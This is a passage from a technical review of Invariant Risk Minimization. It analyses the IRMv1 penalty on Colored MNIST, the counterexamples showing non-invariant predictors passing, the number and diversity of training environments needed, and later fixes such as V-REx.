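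ICP cannot handle images, which is the stronger reason to replace it. It tests subsets of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra input. Peters and colleagues had 8,192 subsets for a dataset with 13 attributes of American school pupils. For the yeast data, they narrowed the candidates to ten genes per target and tested subsets of at most three. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) cites a later proof that finding exactly invariant solutions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Selecting a subset of pixels would also be of little use, since the same pixel can show a hoof in one photograph and grass in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) explains that IRM instead searches a continuous space of transformations, which suits tasks where the causal features are not among the measured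 inputs.

### Invariance and causation

The relation between a variable Y and its direct causes stays the same across environments as long as no environment changes the equation that produces Y. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial, because the distribution of Y given its direct causes depends only on that equation. He traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. He also writes that in a linear model, the causal weights minimise the worst-case squared error over all shifts, however strong, that do not change the equation for Y.

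Inferring causes from invariance is harder because other sets of variables may also pass the test. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) notes that interventions on the causes themselves distinguish the full set of causes from its subsets. In the regression example, the rule that always predicts zero passes because Y averages zero in both training environments. An intervention that set X₁ to 5 would move the average of Y to 5, and the rule would then fail the test.

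Arjovsky and colleagues write that, across all the environments their definition allows, a predictor is invariant if and only if it has the lowest possible OOD risk, and if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. This claim assumes that the model has access to those causes. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that if some causes are unobserved, and their relation to the observed ones shifts between environments, the label's relation to the observed causes can shift too, even though the underlying mechanism has not changed.

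An invariant feature need not be a cause of the label. In the two-bit model, the digit is an effect of the label, yet it is invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as a more useful notion than causation. Their example is the ideal gas law, which holds across experiments although it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which. For prediction, causal assumptions mainly serve to specify which environments could occur.

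### Labels that people assign

Arjovsky and colleagues do not think every task needs IRM. In their closing dialogue, they treat most supervised learning as a causal problem, because people produce the labels by looking at the images. (They attribute the opposite view of digit recognition, that the writer's intended digit produces the pixels, to the causality researcher Bernhard Schölkopf.) If annotators apply the same standards everywhere, the average label for a given image is the same in every environment. A representation that keeps the whole image is then already invariant, and no other representation can have a lower loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, IRM and ERM would learn the same predictor for the range of images that the training data cover.

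According to the dialogue, ERM could still go wrong on such tasks if the environments contain entirely different kinds of image, or if there are too few examples for the size of the network, which favours simple but misleading features. Invariance might help in both cases, but it does not help a model that is too simple for the task. For example, if Y is the square of X, and X is centred on zero with a spread that varies between environments, the only invariant linear rule predicts zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y. For such models, the dialogue recommends reducing the weight on invariance and falling back on ERM.

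### The argument as five premises

The case for using IRM on a real task depends on the following five premises about the data, the objective and the training procedure. If they hold, a network trained with IRM should predict about as well in a new environment as the invariant features allow.

1. **The training data come in environments where the spurious relation differs.** If colour were equally reliable in both training environments of Colored MNIST, it would pass the test, and IRM would keep it because it lowers the loss.
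2. **The relation we want the model to learn is the same in every environment.** Colored MNIST guarantees this for the digit by design. In real data, a shift in an unobserved cause or in how people assign labels could make this false.
3. **What is invariant across the training environments is also invariant elsewhere.** *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) includes this among the conditions for its proof that the two-level objective minimises OOD risk. Arjovsky and colleagues derive it from other assumptions, but only for linear models.
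4. **The practical penalty picks out invariant predictors.** The definition compares w with every possible classifier, while the penalty in IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss.
5. **Training can produce a deep network that satisfies the penalty, using settings chosen without test data.** Validation data from the training environments are a poor guide to these settings, since on Colored MNIST they would favour the colour model.

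## The penalty used in practice and the non-invariant predictors it lets through

The fourth premise in the argument for IRM is that the practical penalty picks out invariant predictors. This premise matters because papers often use "IRM" and "IRMv1" interchangeably, as Kamath and colleagues observe. For the probabilities used in Colored MNIST, the two objectives agree in the limit of a large penalty weight, but if the digit becomes a more reliable cue, they can disagree however large the weight is.

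### From the constraint to a gradient

The constraint in IRM is all or nothing: a classifier either is optimal in every environment or is not. Gradient descent needs a quantity that shrinks gradually as the model improves. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty 𝔻, which measures how far the classifier w is from optimal in environment e:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

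The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the training loss. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM.

To find a suitable 𝔻, they start with squared loss and a linear classifier, because the best classifier for a given representation then has a formula:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e]$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and this optimum. It fails on the regression example from earlier, in which X₁ causes the label and X₂ is an effect of it. Let the representation consist of X₁ and cX₂, so that c = 0 removes the effect, and let w be (1, 0), which predicts X₁. In the environment with σ² = 10, the best weights are 1/11 on the first feature and 10/(11c) on the second. The squared distance is then

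$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{c^2}\right) \quad \text{for } c \neq 0$$

As c shrinks towards zero, the regression puts a larger weight on the second feature to compensate, so the penalty grows without limit. When c is exactly 0, the second feature is always zero and its weight has no effect, so w is optimal and the penalty drops to zero. Gradient descent would move away from this invariant solution because the penalty rises as c approaches zero from either side. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even heavy regularisation of the regression did not fix this.

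The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, which they remove by multiplying through:

$$\mathbb{D}_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top] \, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e] \right\|^2$$

This measures how badly w violates the normal equations, the conditions that define a least-squares solution. In the example it equals 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

A second problem is that the model can reduce this penalty without changing its predictions. If we divide every feature by 10 and multiply the classifier's weights w by 10, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 100. Holding w fixed and training only the representation prevents this. The model loses no predictive power, since the representation can be rescaled instead.

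The fixed classifier can be as simple as the number 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for linear models with convex, differentiable risks. A linear predictor v can be split into a representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e$$

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes if we scale all of v's predictions up or down together. It is therefore enough to ask whether a common rescaling would reduce the loss in any environment. That question makes sense for any differentiable loss, which gives IRMv1:

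$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here Φ is the whole model and outputs the prediction itself. The number w is used only to define the derivative. In practice the gradient is estimated from a sample, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches of the same environment.

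### The penalty on the two-bit model

In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, with loss ½(f − Y)², the derivative for a predictor f is

$$g_e = \mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[f Y]$$

and the penalty is the sum of its squares over the two training environments. With error rates of α = 0.25 for the digit and β = 0.1 or 0.2 for the colour, the average product of digit and label is 1 − 2α = 0.5. For colour and label it is 1 − 2β, or 0.8 and 0.6.

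The first rule is f = 0.5 × digit. E[f²] and E[fY] are both 0.25, so the derivative is zero in each environment. The risk is ½(0.25 − 0.5 + 1) = 0.375 in each environment, or 0.75 in total.

For f = 0.7 × colour, E[f²] is 0.49 in both environments, while E[fY] is 0.56 in one and 0.42 in the other. The derivatives are therefore −0.07 and +0.07, and their squares sum to 0.0098. The risks are 0.185 and 0.325, which sum to 0.51.

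The colour rule therefore has the lower objective until the penalty makes up a difference of 0.24 in risk, which requires λ > 0.24 / 0.0098 ≈ 24.5. ERM's own solution, which uses both cues, is harder to beat:

| Rule | Total risk | Penalty | λ above which the digit rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × digit | 0.75 | 0 | – |
| 0.7 × colour | 0.51 | 0.0098 | 24.5 |
| ERM: 0.29 × digit + 0.60 × colour | 0.436 | 0.0036 | 87 |

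The penalties are small because colour is almost equally reliable in the two training environments. A weight of 0.7 on colour is slightly too low for one environment and slightly too high for the other, and squaring these small errors makes them even smaller.

IRMv1 can combine the two cues in any proportion, and no finite λ leads it to the digit rule exactly. Adding a small colour weight to that rule lowers the risk in proportion to the weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. When the objective is minimised over both weights, the digit outweighs colour only once λ exceeds about 40. At λ = 1,000 the weights are about 0.54 on the digit and 0.10 on colour, and the colour weight falls to about 0.01 at λ = 10,000. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues drew λ for their Colored MNIST networks at random from a range of 100 to 1,000,000. Those networks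 used cross-entropy, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the slow decline in the colour weight makes such large values unsurprising.

The penalty is even weaker early in training if the weights start close to zero. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a model whose prediction depends on a product of two weights, as in a two-layer network. In this model, the IRMv1 penalty has no terms below fourth order in the weights, so it is close to zero when the weights are very small.

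### The original Colored MNIST score

On the full image task, Arjovsky and colleagues report that networks trained with IRMv1 averaged 70.8 ± 0.9% accuracy in training and 66.9 ± 2.5% at test over ten runs. At test, ERM scored 17.1% and the greyscale model scored 73.0%, so IRMv1 removed most of the reliance on colour with only two training environments.

We can estimate how much reliance remained. Suppose the network puts a fraction a of the digits in the correct half and, when its reading of the digit conflicts with the colour, follows the colour in a share r of cases. If colour matches the label with probability c, the expected accuracy is

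$$(1 - r)(0.25 + 0.5a) + r c$$

With c = 0.85 in training and 0.10 at test, the two scores imply that r is about 5% and a is about 90%, compared with a = 96% for the greyscale network. About half of IRMv1's six-point deficit against that network would then come from colour and half from poorer reading of the digits. This split is rough because any memorised training images would inflate the estimate of r.

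Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by comparing how often the label was 1 in each environment for each value of the network's output. The curves for IRMv1 were closer together than those for ERM, but they still differed, especially at extreme outputs. They suggest that this is because few images have such outputs, so small differences there are hard to estimate and remove.

The test score probably overstates how well IRMv1 performs. Kamath and colleagues point out that its settings came from a random search that kept the network with the best minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test one. The ERM score did not come from such a search.

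### A predictor that passes without being invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that testing only linear classifiers could let non-invariant predictors through. Their example is a representation that maps every input to zero. Every linear classifier then performs equally well, so the penalty is zero, even if the average label is not zero and a nonzero constant prediction would do better. Minimising the training loss would normally rule out this predictor. They left open whether minimising the loss and the penalty together could still produce a non-invariant predictor.

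Kamath and colleagues found that the penalty allows a non-invariant predictor in the earlier two-bit example where the digit is the stronger cue in training (α = 0.1, with β = 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 at test). They compared ERM, the full two-level IRM objective, and the scalar version of IRM, which requires the derivative to be exactly zero in every environment and is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows.

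| Objective | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The scalar version relies on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is twice that of full IRM. Here, as λ increases from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to the scalar one and relies more on colour.

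To see why this predictor passes, we can write the derivative as a sum over the values h that the predictor outputs:

$$g_e = \sum_h P^e(f = h) \; h \, \left( h - \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid f = h] \right)$$

Full invariance requires every bracket to be zero, which means each output equals the average label of the examples that receive it. The scalar condition requires only the weighted sum of the brackets to be zero. Every invariant predictor satisfies it, but so do some non-invariant predictors, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

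The table shows the cancellation when the digit is +1 (for −1, all signs reverse).

| | Output | Average label, β = 0.2 | Average label, β = 0.25 | Average label, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with digit | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Colour disagrees with digit | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

In every column, the predictor is too confident when the cues agree and not confident enough when they disagree. At β = 0.2, the error is 0.01 when they agree and 0.09 when they disagree. The two terms still cancel because the cues agree more often than they disagree, and the output is larger when they agree. The terms also cancel at β = 0.9, where both errors are very large.

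Kamath and colleagues credit Léon Bottou, one of the authors of the original IRM paper, with the algebra that explains when this happens. Write the predictor as w₁ × digit + w₂ × colour, with a = 1 − 2α. Subtracting the zero-derivative condition for one environment from that for the other leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. Either w₂ is zero, which gives the digit rule or the zero predictor, or

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

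The square root is real and nonzero only if α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, which falls between these values, so IRMv1 can approach the right answer there. The failure appears when the digit predicts the label correctly more than 85% of the time, which should be an easier case.

The solution does not depend on β, so the predictor has zero penalty at every level of colour reliability, even if more environments of this kind are added. Only the training loss can rule it out, and it does so only if β averages between about 0.29 and 0.71 over the training environments. With cross-entropy, the same kind of failure occurs when α is below 0.077. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) gives a related explanation for that loss. The full condition ties every environment to the same predicted probability, while the scalar condition requires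 only that two averages be equal, and both can change from one environment to the next.

The harm in this example affects the model's confidence but not which class it picks. Like ERM's predictor, the scalar solution always has the same sign as the digit. The formulas show that this holds for every such counterexample with squared loss, because w₁ is always larger than one half and w₂ is always smaller than that in absolute value.

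Experiments with neural networks reproduced the failure only in part. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings, using squared loss. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the counterexample's probabilities, the two methods did about equally well, whereas the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse. The predicted failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour in separate branches, particularly when colour was made the invariant feature, and was generally less visible with cross-entropy. The networks evidently differ from the two-bit model, since they cannot read every digit and may not reach the best solution.

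A small measured penalty is weak evidence of invariance. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports a case in which the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero although the predictions were not invariant.

### Unequal losses and finite samples

Two other results from Kamath and colleagues apply even to the full IRM objective. The first concerns the choice between invariant predictors. Their example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each taking the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone, and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, so "predict 0.3X₁" and "predict 0.3X₂" are both invariant. What changes is how often X₂ is zero, in which case it gives no information about the label. A parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3 controls this, and the losses are

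$$R^e(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R^e(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$$

If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the rule based on X₂ because that rule has the lower training loss. As θ approaches 1/3, that rule's loss rises to 0.50, no better than always predicting zero, while the other rule's loss stays at 0.47. The difference is small, but it shows that IRM need not choose the invariant predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, even if training identifies exactly the right set of invariant predictors.

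Requiring the label and the features to have the same joint distribution in every environment would fix this example, because the loss could not vary between environments. But it would also rule out sensible predictors in other problems. For example, no predictor can meet this requirement if the proportion of positive labels differs between hospitals.

The second result concerns sampling error. Exact invariance is a property of the underlying probabilities, and the frequencies in a finite dataset always differ slightly from them. Kamath and colleagues simulate this with three environments in which α is 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With these exact values, the scalar version of IRM learns the digit rule. When the researchers change (α, β) slightly, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), it learns to predict zero for every input. There are three equations in two weights, and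 after the change their only common solution is zero.

IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such errors because it accepts a small penalty in return for a lower loss. In the same example, its solutions for the exact and altered environments are similar until λ reaches a threshold, where the solution for the altered environments jumps to the zero predictor. This sets an upper limit on λ, but the earlier calculation showed that removing colour requires a large λ. More data should raise the limit, and Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ with the sample size at a suitable rate. They add that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

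### What later penalties repair

The most direct response to the counterexample is to test against a richer set of classifiers. If the classifier could add a multiple of the cube of the output as well as rescale it, the scalar solution would no longer pass, because its derivative in this new direction is about 0.006 in the first training environment. But the square of that derivative is about 0.00003, so the penalty weight would have to be very large to have much effect. Kamath and colleagues call for practical methods with nonlinear classifiers. They also propose accepting any classifier whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best, which would help with sampling error, but they describe how to implement this as an open problem.

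Other proposals keep linear classifiers and change the penalty. Because the original penalty can be arbitrarily small for a representation that is not invariant, Khezeli and colleagues (2021) base a new one on the representation's Gramian matrix, which contains the average products of its features. The derivation of IRMv1 avoided inverting this same matrix.

Some changes to the penalty still do not exclude the counterexample. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty, or adds the variance of the penalties across environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a version that averages the absolute size of the gradient before squaring. These changes may affect training, but any reweighting or change of exponent still gives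 zero penalty to a predictor whose gradient is zero in every environment.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, exclude the scalar solution by combining IRMv1 with V-REx, which penalises the variance of the loss across environments. The digit rule in the counterexample has a loss of 0.18 in every environment, while the scalar solution's loss changes with the reliability of colour, so only the digit rule's loss has zero variance. They prove that, across the two-bit environments with any fixed α, the combined conditions recover the invariant predictors of the full objective. The extra penalty would also favour the better rule in the example with X₁ and X₂, because that rule's loss is constant.

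Their experiments support the added penalty more than the combination. They used the original Colored MNIST and a modified version based on the counterexample, with ten runs of each method:

| Method | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, modified |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx alone | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
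| IRMv1 and V-REx, weights adjusted during training | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 90% |

With fixed weights, the combination did slightly worse than V-REx alone on both tasks, though the differences are within about two standard deviations. The second penalty also adds a weight to tune. Chen and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy with an optimiser that adjusts the weights during training, but this beat V-REx alone by less than one point on each task. IRMv1 beat ERM by 3.5 points even on the modified task, so these networks, like those of Kamath and colleagues, did not fail as badly as the exact solution.

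Equal loss is also the wrong requirement for some problems. In the regression example, the invariant rule "predict X₁" has twice the error in one environment as in the other, so a variance penalty would count against it. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) describes a related conflict, in which some inputs have noisier labels than others and the mix of inputs changes between environments. Its method weights the examples so that an invariant predictor has the same weighted loss in each environment. Where the environments have no inputs in common, the weights are zero and the method reverts to ERM.

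## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

The third premise in the argument for IRM is that whatever is invariant across the training environments is also invariant elsewhere. This can fail even when training solves the IRM objective exactly, because a combination of spurious features may happen to have the same relation to the label in every training environment but a different relation in a new one. Each extra environment rules out some of these coincidences. For linear models, the number of environments needed to rule out all of them grows with the number of spurious features. Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, colour, and two environments are enough.

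### The original guarantee for linear models

Theorem 9 in "Invariant Risk Minimization" gives conditions under which the third premise holds. It assumes that the data in each environment e come from two equations:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

Z₁ contains the invariant features, and the weights γ that link them to the label are the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ contains all other features, which may correlate with Z₁ and with the noise in any way. The model receives only X, a vector of d numbers formed by mixing Z₁ and Z₂ with a fixed matrix S. Some linear map must recover Z₁ from X. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other d − r.

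The training environments must also be diverse in a particular sense, which Arjovsky and colleagues call linear general position of degree r. There must be more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them, and for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$$

The vectors (one for each training environment) must span more than d − r dimensions. If they do, a classifier on top of Φ that is optimal in all the training environments is also optimal in every environment the two equations allow.

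The diversity condition is easier to understand if we read x as the difference between a linear predictor's weights and those of the true invariant rule. The vector above is then half the gradient of the predictor's mean squared error in environment e. The classifier is optimal in that environment only if Φ maps this gradient to zero. But a matrix of rank r maps only d − r dimensions to zero. If each wrong predictor's gradients across the training environments span more than d − r dimensions, Φ cannot map them all to zero, so every wrong predictor fails the optimality condition in at least one of those environments.

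With 20 inputs, the formula gives 39 environments for a representation of rank 1 and 12 for one of rank 10. Yet in the simulations with ten-dimensional X₁ and X₂, which also have 20 inputs, IRM estimated the weights well from three environments. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and many problems evidently need far fewer environments.

The earlier regression example, with d = 2, shows how much stricter the condition is than necessary. At rank 1 the formula gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, so the theorem requires at least four environments. Even a hundred would not satisfy the diversity condition if they differed only in σ², because the vector for the predictor that always outputs zero is −σ²(1, 2), which points in the same direction whatever σ² is. The combination 2X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with the label at every value of σ², so predicting zero from it passes the test, although an intervention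 on X₂ would create a correlation. IRM still finds the right rule from two environments because predicting zero has a high training loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the diversity condition holds for all sets of environments except a set of measure zero. They tried to extend the argument to non-linear representations by assuming that each environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but could not state a suitable condition and prove that it usually holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues add two criticisms of the linear theorem. First, it does not connect the rank r to the IRM objective, so it does not guarantee that solving the objective gives a representation of the required rank. Second, for images, d is the number of pixels, which may be far larger than the number of features that matter, so the theorem would require an extremely large number of environments.

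### One environment more than there are environmental dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues get a sharper answer by specifying how the features arise. In their model, the label y is +1 with a fixed probability η and −1 otherwise. The label then generates two sets of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features z_c and the environmental features z_e each follow a Gaussian distribution, centred at one point for positive labels and at the opposite point for negative ones. The centre μ_c and variance σ_c² of z_c are the same in every environment, while those of z_e may change between environments. The model receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f never maps two different pairs (z_c, z_e) to the same x. There are d_e environmental features and E training environments. As in the two-bit analysis, each environment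 is assumed to have unlimited data.

Suppose the function f that generates observations from the invariant and environmental features is linear. If the number of training environments, E, exceeds the dimension of the environmental features, d_e, then except in degenerate cases every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the environmental features. If E ≤ d_e and the environmental features' means in the E environments are linearly independent, some representation uses environmental features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. Minimising IRM's objective therefore favours a solution that relies on features that may change.

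A case with two environmental features shows how this happens. Suppose all variances are 1 and the environmental centres are (2, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 2) in the second. Neither feature is invariant on its own, but their sum has its centre at 3 in both environments. The best classifier for a Gaussian feature depends only on its centre and variance, so the same classifier is optimal for the sum in both. Suppose there is also one invariant feature with its centre at 1, and a test environment with the environmental centres reversed to (−2, −1). With balanced classes, the accuracies are as follows.

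| Features used | Each training environment | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the environmental features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

All three predictors pass the test exactly, and of the three, IRM selects the one in the last row. The row above it illustrates another result, that a predictor using only environmental features can make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

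A third training environment centred at (1, 1) would reveal the coincidence, because the sum would then be centred at 2. If the third environment were centred at (1.5, 1.5), the sum would still be 3, because that point lies on the line between the first two centres. The theorem excludes degenerate cases like this one.

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. On data like the training data, the invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental ones 99.8%. Across five runs with different environments, IRM did about as well as ERM when trained on up to six environments, so it failed badly when the correlations reversed. With seven or more, its accuracy under reversal was close to that of the best invariant predictor. In some runs it found the invariant solution with only six. Rosenfeld and colleagues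 attribute this to the misleading solution being a single point in that case, which makes it hard for the optimiser to reach. For the same problem and a representation of rank 3, Theorem 9 would require more than nine environments.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same number for a linear regression model in which the label also generates the spurious features. When k of the d feature dimensions are invariant, their sufficient condition is that the differences between environments span all d − k spurious directions, which requires at least d − k + 1 environments.

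### The non-linear case

Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a predictor for non-linear representations that nearly satisfies IRM's condition and fails in new environments however many training environments there are, unless these come close to covering the possibilities. The construction uses a property of Gaussians in many dimensions. Nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from their centre, which is √d_e when the variance is 1. A ball slightly larger than that, drawn around the centre of each class in each training environment, therefore contains almost all the training examples. The predictor follows a different rule inside and outside these balls:

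1. For an input inside any of the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features.
2. For an input outside all of them, it outputs the environmental features as well.
3. The classifier on top uses the weights that ERM would choose for all the features.

Inside the balls, the predictor is identical to the best invariant predictor. Outside them, it is identical to ERM's.

The difference between this predictor and the invariant one barely affects the penalty. With 100 environmental features and balls whose radius is √2 times the typical distance, the theorem's bound on the share of training examples outside the balls is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. The penalty is proportional to the square of this share. The few examples outside may even lower the training loss, since ERM's rule is more accurate on data like the training data. A training set of ordinary size would probably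 contain no examples that distinguish the two predictors.

In a new environment whose centre is far enough from all the training centres, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks quickly with distance. This bound assumes that the training environments are similar enough for ERM's weights on the environmental features to suit each of them reasonably well.

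Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude from this that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the non-linear setting. But the theorem proves only that a bad solution with a nearly optimal objective exists, not that gradient descent would find it, and there is no obvious reason why a network would learn a rule that switches at the edge of the training data. The theorem does show that a low penalty and a low training loss together do not guarantee that a predictor will work on inputs unlike those in training.

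Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. They cite related work arguing that IRM can outperform ERM only if the environments share much of their input range. In a second case, Kamath and colleagues examine when a small range of training environments can identify the predictors that are invariant over a much broader class. They report that this is impossible in general but possible under some conditions on the environments.

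Other work also obtains positive results by making stronger assumptions. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) states that, under its assumptions about how the data are generated, a predictor that solves its version of the objective remains invariant in all environments. This is consistent with the construction above, which assumes almost nothing about f except that the features can be recovered from x.

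### Using more than the average label

For linear f, IRM needs d_e + 1 environments partly because of what it compares, and the data may contain enough information to manage with fewer. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, one can compute the covariance matrix of the inputs that share a label in each of two environments. The invariant features contribute equally to both matrices, so subtracting one from the other cancels their contribution. If σ_e² differs between the two environments, the nonzero directions of the resulting matrix are exactly the environmental ones, so two environments are enough to reveal all of these directions, however many there are. Comparing the average input for each label across environments would also work, but E averages give at most E − 1 independent differences, so this method again needs d_e + 1 environments.

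Invariant-feature subspace recovery is based on these comparisons. Its advantage depends on assuming that each class has the same distribution of invariant features in every environment. IRM does not need this assumption. The assumption fails in the regression example, where the subtraction would discard X₁, as feature matching does.

Another modification, the information-bottleneck version of IRM (IB-IRM), favours low-entropy representations, which retain less information about the input. This helps most when the invariant features already determine the label, because the spurious features are then redundant and favouring low entropy encourages the model to drop them. It would not solve the two-feature Gaussian case above, because the sum of the environmental features is a single number that is as compact as the invariant feature and more accurate in training.

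### Why two environments are enough on Colored MNIST

Theorem 9 does not explain IRM's success on Colored MNIST. As Kamath and colleagues note, the two-bit model does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because flipping a sign is not the same as adding independent noise. But the model is small enough to check every case.

There are four possible inputs: two digit classes, each in two colours. A representation can only decide which of these inputs to treat as the same, and there are 15 ways to do this. For each one, we can compare the average label in the two training environments. Only three pass:

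- one that separates the inputs by digit class;
- one that treats all four inputs as the same;
- one that records only whether digit and colour agree.

The second and third give an average label of zero for every value, so only the digit is useful for prediction. The same three pass for any two different levels of colour reliability, so in principle the environments need to differ only slightly.

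The construction for the non-linear case does not apply to Colored MNIST. All four combinations of digit class and colour occur in training, and the test environment changes only how often each one occurs. A predictor therefore has no region without training data where it could follow a different rule undetected. Real photographs from a new country may well contain backgrounds unlike any in the training images, so success on Colored MNIST is weak evidence that IRM would work on them.

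Two environments can be too few when there is a second spurious feature. Suppose each image also has a black or white border that predicts the label. Colour is right 90% of the time and the border 80% in the first environment, and the two figures are swapped in the second. The two cues are independent given the label. A representation could record the digit and how many of the two cues point to class 1. When both do, the odds in favour of class 1 from the cues alone are 36 to 1 in each environment. When the cues disagree, the odds are even. The representation is therefore exactly invariant across the training environments. The best classifier using it is 91.5% accurate in training, compared with 75% for the digit alone, so IRM selects this representation. If both cues are right only 10% of the time at test, the classifier's accuracy falls to 14.5%.

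*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* adds a second spurious correlation to Colored MNIST. IRMv1 did well in test environments similar to the training ones but had low accuracy when both correlations were reversed. The paper's method, which uses meta-learning to enforce invariance, had roughly the same accuracy across environments, though performance dropped slightly.

### How different the environments must be

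More environments help only if they differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the invariance the method is meant to find. Even large differences may not help. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* reports that under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, IRM and ERM converge to the same solution and behave similarly on finite samples.

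Any difference in colour's reliability is enough for the exact objective, but IRMv1 needs a larger one. In the two-bit model, a rule that predicts from colour with weight w has a penalty of 2w²g², where g is the difference in reliability between the two environments. Halving the difference cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty weight must be four times as large to compensate.

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested how different the two training environments must be for IRMv1 to work on the images themselves. They set the environments' colour-flip probabilities to 0.2 + g/2 and 0.2 − g/2, where g is the difference between them. Colour is then 80% reliable on average for any g, so any improvement must come from the difference between the environments, not from colour being a weaker cue overall. Averaged over ten trials, IRMv1 beat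 ERM at every nonzero g. Its test accuracy rose above 50% once g reached 0.05 and approached the 70.6% of their greyscale model as g grew. In the original Colored MNIST, g is 0.1.

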